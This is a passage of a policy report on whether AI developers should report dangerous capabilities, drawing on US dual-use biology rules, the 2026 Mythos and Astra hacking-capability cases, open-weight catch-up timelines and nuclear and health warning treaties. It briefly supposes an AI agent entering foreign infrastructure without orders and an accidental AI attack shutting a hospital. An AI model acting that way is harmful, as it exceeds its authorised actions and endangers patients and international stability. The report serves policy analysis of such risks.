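- changing which species or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct agent on the list.

In 2014 the government extended the duty to the institutions where scientists work. Official slides by Andrew Hebbeler reduce the test to three questions: whether the research involves a listed agent, whether it aims to produce a listed effect, and whether it meets the definition of dual-use research of concern. The first takes seconds to answer, while the third can take a committee. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) describes the process that follows:

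1. The lead scientist checks her work against the list of agents and the list of effects, and tells her institution's review committee as soon as it might qualify.
2. The committee, which has at least five members, decides whether the work meets the definition and weighs its risks and benefits with her.
3. The institution notifies the government within 30 days, even if the committee has decided that the work does not meet the definition.
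4. If the work does meet it, the institution has 90 days from the committee's decision to send the funding agency a draft plan for reducing the risk. The agency has 60 days to finalise and approve it, and the work should wait until the plan is in place.
5. The committee reviews the plan at least once a year.

A plan can change the experiment, add security, require a check that existing drugs or vaccines still work, or settle how the scientists will publish. If none of that is enough, the agency can classify the research, stop funding it, or ask the scientists to leave details out of the paper.

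Both H5N1 teams would have had to report at the first step, because bird flu is on the list of agents and making a virus spread more easily is one of the listed effects. This includes the Rotterdam laboratory, because the 2014 policy covers foreign institutions that receive American money for work with listed agents. The committees and NIH could then have debated publication before either team wrote a paper.

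Two details of this process would be useful in a system for AI. The notice in step 3 covers committees' negative decisions too, so officials can see when one institution clears work that another would flag. AI developers could likewise report the tests they judged reassuring. The 2014 policy also tells institutions not to treat the "dual-use" label as a mark against a project, and the label generally does not mean the work should stop. AI developers would have much less reason to withhold a report if they expected it to be treated the same way.

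The timetable would suit AI less well. An institution and its agency can spend 150 days on a plan while the experiment is on hold. If an AI company held back a model for that long, a competitor five months behind could catch up and release its own.

### From a short list to a ban

The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy kept the list to 15 as a compromise, because reviewing such research would be new to many institutions. When it asked the public about the scope of the 2014 rules, 11 of the 18 comments favoured the proposed scope or a narrower one. Officials added guidance in 2017 for research that could produce pandemic pathogens, then combined the rules into one broader policy in May 2024. The University of California quotes a definition, apparently from the 2024 policy, that covers research whose results someone could misuse with minor modification at most. It drops the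 earlier requirement that they could misuse the results "directly".

Institutions had a year to prepare for that policy. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that told the science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes pathogens more dangerous. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety practitioners judged the 2024 policy, write that the government introduced it and then quickly rescinded it. The formal replacement came in July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

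The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) drops the list of agents. Its seven effects are nearly the same as those of 2012, but they now apply to any biological agent if the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The government will not fund research that meets this definition. Research that might meet it needs a review by a new independent body, which should give its recommendation within 90 days.

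Before applying for funding, scientists must state in writing whether their work is dangerous gain-of-function research. If a funded project unexpectedly turns out to be such research, they must halt it at once and notify their institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report this can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

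The policy was not fully in place by early December 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that projects flagged in 2025 will stay paused until NIH sets its own requirements. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that implementation was due in mid-November, but no news of the guidance had appeared by the end of that month. The deadline is unclear because the policy gives agencies 120 days for guidance in one place and 180 in another.

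### How well the system has worked

A low number of flagged projects could mean that dangerous research is rare or that scientists fail to report it. The published evidence does little to show which explanation is right. The 2012 policy asked agencies to report the number of relevant projects to the White House twice a year, but it did not ask them to publish those numbers.

In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the health department's rules for research on pandemic pathogens. It found that the rules were not clear enough about how likely a dangerous result had to be before a project needed review. The department had reviewed only three projects under these rules.

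A dispute in October 2022 showed how work could fall outside the rules. Scientists at Boston University posted a draft paper about a hybrid coronavirus they had made. An official at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases told reporters she wished the university had informed the institute first. The university replied that it had no duty to do so, because it had paid for the experiments itself and the institute's money had only helped develop the tools. The 2014 policy could cover privately funded work at a university that took federal money, but only if the work involved a listed agent, and the coronavirus was not listed.

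There is also some evidence of false alarms. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects have been on hold since 2025 because they might involve dangerous gain-of-function research. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some concern antibodies with no direct link to a pathogen. This is a strange selection for a policy aimed at pandemics, though a pause doesn't prove that officials were wrong about a project.

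The government expects the new policy to be easier to follow. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), describes the earlier policies as complex and subjective and the new one as a single clear standard. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the new policy's wording is so uncertain that it could prove either too lenient or too strict, 虎嗅网 reports. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, believes the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe laboratories and training rather than risk banning work that helps detect and treat illness.

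The 2026 policy gives officials a way to estimate how much scientists fail to report. Each year the review body may randomly audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists declare that their work is not dangerous. If there were 1,000 such statements and an audit of 250 found five wrong, officials could estimate that about 20 were wrong in total. The body must also publish an annual report on its recommendations.

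Random audits would be less informative for AI, because there are so few leading models. Suppose developers declared 40 models harmless in a year, nine of them wrongly, and government testers thoroughly checked ten at random. There would be about a 5% chance that the testers found none of the nine errors, which would make the developers' judgement look excellent. Officials would do better to test every model.

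### Applying the precedent to AI

Supporters of capability reporting can cite much of this history in their favor. Presidents of both parties have kept some version of the duty to flag dangerous work. The process gives scientists a named committee, an agency and a deadline, which an AI researcher with an alarming result usually lacks. Much research with dangerous agents has gone ahead under this oversight.

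A critic could answer that officials wrote the first policy only after a scandal, left most private research alone and relied on scientists to report their own work. When the government finally became strict, it stopped tuberculosis projects. Both readings are fair. The history shows that a reporting procedure can run for years without ending a field of research, but not that it catches the most dangerous work.

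The hardest part of this oversight to copy for AI is the government's financial leverage over laboratories. An American university that breaks the rules can lose federal grants, and few could do without them. The leading AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers. The government could make reporting a condition of its contracts with them, but a company that values secrecy more than federal business could decline the contracts.

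Oversight of biology research has the same problem with private laboratories, and it remains unsolved. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that federal policies generally do not cover privately funded research. The May 2025 order gave the science office 180 days to develop a strategy for research without federal money, according to PolicyRisk. Fourteen months later, the new policy left the matter to a working group and acknowledged that covering everyone would take a new law. Jones Day (2026) still described those steps as something the group would explore in mid-November. If grants and executive orders can't cover a private virus laboratory, they are unlikely to cover a private AI company, which supports the argument for a statutory duty.

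One part of the American system, the Federal Select Agent Program, does cover private laboratories. It regulates who may possess, use and transfer certain pathogens and toxins, regardless of who funds the work. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a law regulating who may hold the weights of certain models, which would still need a rule for deciding which models to cover.

That rule would be harder to write than a list of germs, because a developer can't check a model's weights for the ability to break into a hospital's computers the way a scientist can check her freezer for the anthrax bacterium. The 2014 process suggests a partial solution. It used an easy question to decide who had to answer the difficult ones, and for AI that first question could be about computing power.

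Biologists' experience also weakens the case for waiting for a perfect list of dangerous AI capabilities. The list used in biology did not cover the Boston coronavirus, and the government has now replaced it with a judgement of each project's risk. A reporting system for AI would have to start with that kind of judgement, and developers would probably make complaints similar to those about the 2026 policy.

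Timing is the other large difference. A virologist applying for a grant usually knows what she hopes to make, so a committee can object before she makes it. A dangerous AI capability is often found only after the model has been trained, when it is too late to change the plan. But a company that trains a model on thousands of hacking exercises has a fair idea of what the model will be able to do, and it could tell the government its plan before training, as the virologist tells the committee hers.

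The 24-hour rule is a better model for surprises than the review of proposals. A developer that applied it to AI would pause training when a test showed an unexpected ability, lock down the unfinished weights and notify officials the next day. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would allow seven days. Pausing costs a developer more than it costs most biology laboratories, because expensive chips sit idle. A sensible version of the rule would therefore let training resume as soon as the developer had secured the weights and notified officials.

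The biology rules would do little about the pathogen-design tool in the 2024 clearinghouse scenario. The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even research to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country or institution that the government considers a concern. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of agencies will instead monitor the overlap between AI and biology. Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey argue in *Nature* that dual-use policies should take account of AI, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. For now, a federally funded scientist could build the tool and use it to design a dangerous virus without triggering the ban. The ban would apply only when she proposed to make the virus.

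## How much time early warning has bought

Early reports help only if defenders have time to act on them. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that a model had become, or might have become, dangerously good at hacking. Judging by the dates, a warning at release gives defenders roughly four to seven months before anyone can download a comparable model. That is long enough to fix one flaw, but not the thousands such a model can find.

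### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. By then its staff had spent several weeks using the model to search for zero-days. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three of the thousands it found. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in FFmpeg, a video program, that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control.

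UK AISI's test of the model was much like the replica hospital test. It simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. But the network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The result therefore applies to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered.

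Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave defenders the model while keeping it from the public. The first group had about 50 members, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, many of which had used the model for weeks before the announcement. On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new group covered power, water and healthcare, which the first had not covered well, so much of the healthcare sector waited at least eight weeks longer than the big software companies. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

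What governments gained from early notice is less clear. Anthropic wrote on 7 April that it had been in "ongoing discussions" with US officials about the model's abilities, but it didn't say when they began, so officials may have had months of warning or only days. Most of the publicly visible defensive work came from companies that had the model themselves, so Glasswing is better evidence for early access than for private reports to an agency.

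### How many flaws got fixed

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Openwall (2026), a security site, recorded the May figures:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| No known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

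The number of unpatched flaws tripled, even though the share with a patch doubled. Between the two dates, maintainers patched about three flaws a day while Anthropic reported about 21. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

The true backlog is probably smaller. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some may be mistaken, and Anthropic can miss patches that maintainers release quietly. It also lowered its totals in November after finding duplicates, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). But the security company VulnCheck found several patches that seem to have come out before Anthropic reported the flaw, so not every patch can be credited to the early warning.

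There are too few people to review and patch all the flaws that AI models find. Anthropic wrote in a May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that a severe flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. By November its models had found 37,966 possible flaws, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them.

Companies that fix their own code have moved faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos. Microsoft released more than 200 fixes on 9 June, its largest monthly batch ever. SANS, a security training organisation, attributes this to AI tools. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 severe flaws by 22 May, but Anthropic's update didn't give the total number they had fixed. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic was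 asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

Anthropic has partly answered that objection. For each flaw on its list, it publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from the details but doesn't reveal them. When it later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that it matches. A developer could do the same with a capability report, which would let it keep the report secret and still prove, after an attack, what it had known and when.

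A patch doesn't protect a hospital until somebody installs it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos built eight working attacks on its own from 18 recent Firefox patches. It built another eight from 21 patches to the core of Windows. Once criminals have a similar model, a hospital that takes two months to install its updates, as many did before WannaCry, will be exposed for most of that time.

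### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's warning about Astra came much closer to release. The company began releasing the model on 3 September, 27 days after saying it could not rule out the Critical level for hacking and two days after confirming that rating.

Those dates show when OpenAI told the public. Officials may have known earlier through the June order's voluntary process, so the dates give only the minimum warning they had.

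In 27 days, a software maintainer could write a patch for a severe flaw if she knew which flaw to fix, but she wouldn't learn that from a warning about an AI capability. A hospital could check its backups and install overdue updates in that time, but it couldn't replace an old records system.

Defenders still had time after 3 September because OpenAI kept Astra's weights private. Criminals who wanted the ability without OpenAI's controls would have to steal the weights, get around the safeguards, or wait for somebody to publish a comparable model.

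### How quickly open-weight models catch up

In July, UK AISI tried to measure how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. It reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

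The range comes largely from GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On short tests of particular hacking skills, it matched models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks that require a long series of steps, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI has fewer simulations than short tests, so it considers the second comparison weaker. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

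In May, American testers at CAISI (2026) used a broader set of tests and found a longer lag. They estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind across five subjects. AISI estimated a five-month lag for the same model, based on its short hacking tests.

AISI warned that its figures don't predict how soon open-weight models will match a jump as large as Mythos. Later releases give some idea:

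- By mid-May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, equalling Mythos's April result, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).
- In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 finished it once in 10 attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The company has since released the weights, TechInformed reports.
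- On 14 August, Z.ai said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Kimi K3 was still much weaker than Mythos at turning known flaws into attacks. In 41 tests of this skill, it never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so in 20 on average. In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep said no open-weight model was close to Mythos at this.

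Within weeks, GLM-5.3 made that judgement look dated. Lambert (2026) argues in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that it crossed the threshold Mythos had set. If Z.ai kept to its schedule, the weights came out around 28 August, less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. Lambert writes about AI and says he isn't a security expert, so this measurement is weaker than AISI's, but it falls within AISI's range. On 2 June, Anthropic had predicted that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months.

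### How much time is left

The time defenders have depends on three things. Let *d* be the time between discovering the ability and releasing the model, *L* the lag before a comparable open-weight model appears, and *w* the time between the discovery and the moment defenders hear about it. Then

time left = *d* + *L* − *w*.

Suppose the developer discovers the capability a month before release. Under a common rule in software security, someone who finds a flaw waits 90 days before publishing it if it still has no patch. The last column shows how much time is left if a vendor uses all 90 days.

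| When defenders hear | 4-month lag | 7-month lag | Left after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| At discovery | 5 months | 8 months | 2 to 5 months |
| At release | 4 months | 7 months | 1 to 4 months |
| A month after release | 3 months | 6 months | 0 to 3 months |

If a quick vendor patches a severe flaw in two weeks and users take another 45 days to install the patch, the whole job takes about two months, which fits every row. But that timetable is for one flaw whose details the vendor already has. Clearing the open-source backlog takes too long to fit any row.

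Waiting for certainty shortens the time defenders have to prepare. Spending a month on a second test before warning hospitals gives them a month less, which moves them down one row in the table. With Astra, the 25 days between the first announcement and the confirmation were about a sixth of the time defenders had at the shorter lag. If the lag holds, open-weight models will match Astra between early January and early April 2027.

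The figures in the table could be too high, because a thief or a good jailbreak can end the wait at any time, or too low, because having a capable model is only one step towards an attack. Lambert reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation, used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from any Firefox user who visited it, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit.

The lag is also narrowing, which is worrying. If it narrows again by as much as it has since 2025, it will be 2 to 4 months, and a report made a month after release will leave only 1 to 3 months of warning.

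When a developer publishes the weights of the first model with an ability, *L* is zero, so all of the warning has to come before release. Z.ai's two-week delay was therefore useful, but it lasted only as long as the average time to patch one severe flaw.

Defending against biological threats takes far longer. Britain approved the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was extraordinarily fast. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut this to 100 days, but that is still longer than the three months in the table's worst case. Vaccine makers also need to know which pathogen to work on, and a report that a model can design pathogens may not identify it. In the meantime, governments could screen DNA orders better and stockpile masks. AISI's lag covers only hacking,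 so the wait for a comparable biological model could be much longer or shorter.

### Giving defenders the model first

Anthropic justifies staged access by arguing that a few organisations can protect many others. If Microsoft fixes Windows, every hospital that installs the update benefits, even if it has no access to Mythos. For most of the partners it added in June, Anthropic estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Staged access also gives a developer time to build safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a public release.

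Access to the model is more useful to a software company than a warning alone, because the company can use the model to find flaws in its own code. It also spreads fewer secrets than sending a detailed report to 200 organisations, because each partner learns mainly about its own flaws.

The main drawback is the limited scale of access. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need the best tools, but by June it had admitted about 200. In October it announced three levels of access that security professionals can apply for, so a hospital's security team no longer has to wait for an invitation. But a small hospital may have nobody with the time or skill to use the model, and it will depend on its suppliers.

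Developers also gain less from restricting their own models as open-weight models improve. Lawfare, a law and national security publication, points out that researchers are getting better at finding bugs with free models. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Defenders outside Glasswing can use these cheaper models, but so can criminals. Restricting the strongest model still helps until free models catch up at building attacks, which took a few months in 2026.

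Staged access would give defenders more time if developers also paid for repairs. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Since, by its own figures, maintainers can't keep up with the flaws its models already find, more of the money should probably go to the people who write the patches.

### What might have happened without a warning

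A few weeks before the end of October, Lambert suggested that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos's weights had become public in April. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. Critical flaws in popular software then emerged in a rush that people called "Black October", and there were more reports of hacking. On 30 October he wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it.

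The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3 have at least two possible explanations. Defenders may have made good use of the months since April, or people may have exaggerated the danger. Nobody can tell which, because there was no similar release without a warning to compare it with. Z.ai gave only two weeks' notice of GLM-5.3, but defenders had already been preparing for such a model because of Mythos.

Both American warnings were also given voluntarily by the developers. If a developer gives no warning, there is no date to measure from, and it may release its model sooner, so defenders would normally get less time than they did with Mythos or Astra. Both cases also involved hacking, where defenders can use the dangerous model itself to fix security flaws.

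Researchers could learn more by comparing break-ins through software that Glasswing partners maintain with break-ins through similar software whose makers had no early access. They would have to choose the comparison carefully, because Anthropic picked partners whose software matters to the most people, and attackers prefer the same targets. A simple count could therefore make early access look useless even if it had prevented many attacks.

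## Sharing warnings between governments

Most of the hospitals that a new hacking model could be used to attack are outside the country where it was developed. If an American developer warns only American officials about such a model, hospitals in Kenya or Portugal will be no better prepared unless those officials pass the warning on.

Governments have reason to share warnings because a capability released in one country soon reaches others. Once Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights, criminals anywhere could download them, so hospitals everywhere needed time to prepare. Governments also have selfish reasons to warn each other. NotPetya began in 2017 as an attack on Ukraine, but it also crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. A country that keeps a warning to itself can still be hurt by attacks on foreign computers it depends on, and a pathogen would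 cross borders even more easily.

The case against sharing warnings is that a rival learns from them what is possible and where to look, and its intelligence service might use that information to attack. After his September 2026 summit with President Xi Jinping, President Trump said that the United States led China in AI by at least a year. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

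This objection is much weaker once the developer announces the capability. Anthropic publicly announced Mythos's hacking skills on 7 April, so a private note to Beijing repeating this the next day would have revealed nothing new. Before an announcement, the harm depends on how much the warning helps the rival. Suppose a developer discovers a capability a month before release, and a comparable open-weight model normally follows four months after release. Foreign hospitals that hear at discovery get five months to prepare instead of four. If the warning also helps rivals catch up two weeks sooner, those hospitals gain only two weeks, and hospitals at home, which would have heard early anyway, lose two. If it helps rivals catch up more than a month sooner, hospitals both at home and abroad have less time to prepare than they would have had without the warning.

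### The 1986 nuclear convention

Governments have already agreed to warn each other about nuclear accidents. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union didn't announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

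A country must give notice of an accident that releases radioactive material, or is likely to, if the release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's radiological safety. This covers accidents at reactors, at fuel and waste plants, and during several other uses of radioactive material. The country must notify the International Atomic Energy Agency and the countries that may be affected "forthwith", but the convention sets no deadline in hours.

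The country first reports the nature of the accident, the time and, where appropriate, the exact location. It then sends what it knows about the cause, the amount and make-up of the release, the weather, its own radiation measurements and the steps it is taking to protect people. It must keep updating this information and can mark parts of it as confidential. None of the information would help neighbouring countries build a reactor or a bomb, and nearly all of it helps them protect themselves.

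The convention sets no penalty for failing to report an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium-106, but no government reported an accident. Olivier Masson and colleagues traced it in a 2019 paper to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak plant reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that an accident had happened there. The amounts that reached the rest of Europe were too small to endanger health, so Russia could also have argued that it didn't have to report a leak even if one had occurred.

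Both times, instruments in other countries detected what the responsible government had not reported. Foreign officials have no instrument that can detect an AI model's abilities before release, so they depend much more on the other government's honesty.

### The International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations, which 196 countries have accepted, are more precise about timing. Under the 2005 version, national officials should assess urgent reports of disease within 48 hours. If an outbreak might be an international emergency, they must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing it.

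To decide, they use a flowchart called the decision instrument. Four diseases always require notice: smallpox, polio from the wild virus, SARS, and human infection with a new type of influenza. For anything else, officials ask four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

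A country must notify the WHO if the answer to any two of these questions is yes. It then sends laboratory results, case and death counts, the source of the risk if known, and the measures it has taken. The WHO can also ask a country to confirm news reports or rumours, and the country has 24 hours to send at least an initial reply.

Covid-19 tested these rules. The WHO's office in China learned of the Wuhan outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the city health commission's website. It asked for information on 1 January, and Chinese officials provided details on 3 January. The Associated Press later reported that Chinese government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome, which vaccine makers needed to begin work, more than a week before China published it on 11 January.

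Countries that report disease threats promptly can suffer for it. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and within days Britain, the United States and many others had restricted travel from southern Africa. The International Health Regulations bar governments from restricting travel more than they need to, but nobody can force them to comply. A government that warned others about one of its own companies' models could expect some of them to ban the model.

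### Adapting the treaties to abilities

Neither treaty closely matches the replica hospital test, because both concern events, and in the test nothing leaked and nobody fell ill. The health regulations come closer because their definition of an event includes an occurrence that creates a potential for disease, but even that definition would be hard to apply to a worrying result on a computer.

The decision instrument would be fairly easy to adapt. Officials could ask whether an ability could cause serious harm, whether it is new, whether people in other countries could soon have it, and whether defenders there would need to act. The hospital-breaking model would probably get four yeses. But almost any model sold worldwide would get a yes to the third question, so governments might want to require three yeses instead of two.

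### Cooperation among allies

The nearest thing to a warning system among friendly countries is a network of government AI institutes. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with nine countries and the European Union as members, and was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The members include the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, but not China. They have run joint exercises to work out how to test agents and how to test models in different languages. These exercises help members understand each other's results, but don't oblige them to report alarming ones.

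American and British testers have gone further by testing models together. In late 2024 they tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3. With joint testing, neither government has to decide whether to warn the other. But even close allies can't count on this access, as Britain found when the Trump administration asked companies to withhold their models.

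### The US–China channel

The United States and China have tried to set up a channel for AI emergencies since 2023. At their first formal talks, in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The two countries still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Mythos then alarmed both governments enough to revive the idea of a channel in spring 2026.

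The United States and China announced a communication channel for AI incidents after the September summit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "SI" where Beijing writes "AI". Each statement describes a dialogue about risks and benefits and a separate channel for incidents. InfoCom reports that neither government announced when the channel would open, which incidents would qualify or what each side would share.

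Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the US-China plan on 10 November as a direct channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That exchange is the part of the plan closest to capability reporting, but officials can compare testing methods without revealing results.

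The channel's most obvious use is to prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that if an American AI agent got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that nobody had ordered it to. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, gives the example of an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital.

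Chinese negotiators apparently wanted to settle the details in November. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reprints an account by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media outlet that is linked to Chinese state television and spoke to people involved in the talks. The open questions it lists are what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. The 1986 convention and the health regulations had to cover much the same questions.

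Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks.

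The Shenzhen meeting doesn't seem to have been the exchange that the two governments had promised to hold by November. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that officials had scheduled the exchange for 27 November. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published five days after the leaders met, still described it as due that month. It is unclear whether the exchange took place.

### What governments know about their own developers

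Even a well-designed channel may have little information to pass on. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute and the AI policy researcher Simon Hedlin argue in an article for Project Syndicate, which appeared in Slovenian in Delo, that Washington and Beijing must first find a way to get the information from their own companies. A Spanish version, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, places the summit "last month", so they probably wrote it in October.

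The United States has no federal reporting law. China's government, by contrast, has plenty of power over technology companies, but it divides oversight among the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the economic planning commission and others, and some of these agencies lack technical skill. Many of the best testers work at private institutes that can't demand access to a company's most advanced models or its internal logs. The government has sent officials to Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models, but it has no central body for AI safety.

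Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, similarly told VOA that both countries first need domestic reporting systems, and then an agreed threshold for warning each other.

Lee and Hedlin are right about advance warnings, since a government can't pass on a finding it has never heard about. But even without domestic reporting, a channel could be useful in an emergency. If Chinese officials found an unknown agent in a hospital's network, they could ask Washington, and American officials could then question the developers. The answer might take days, as it did when OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face breach, but a reply that officials were checking might be enough to prevent retaliation.

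China may also develop a way to classify models before release. Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, are preparing a system with three zones, Delo reports. Developers could publish green models in full, release yellow ones in stages with access for vetted researchers, and hold red ones back until a review is complete. A developer's decision to classify a model as red would be the kind of judgement a capability report is meant to convey. If American developers used similar zones, the two governments could share a model's colour without saying why the model received it.

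### Three designs

| | Who hears | What they could safely receive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies only | Governments with secure channels and compatible tests | Test results and, for a few, the method | Most of the world's hospitals get no warning |
| A channel between rivals | Washington and Beijing | Notice of accidents, theft and attacks under way | Either side can stop answering |
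| An international body | Any country that joins | Only what officials would be willing to publish | Slow, and the leading countries may stay out |

A system for allies could start soonest, because many of them already exchange classified information and test models in similar ways. It would have to stay small to keep a secret. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking, as assumed earlier, a warning sent to five governments has about a 10% chance of getting out. Pax Silica, an American-led group for protecting AI supply chains, has 26 signatories, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*. Sending the warning to all of them would raise the chance to about 41%.

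Of the three designs, only the channel between rivals could directly prevent a misunderstanding between the two most powerful countries. Koh's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. China cancelled those meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they didn't resume until 2024. One side might likewise close an AI channel in the kind of crisis where it would be most useful.

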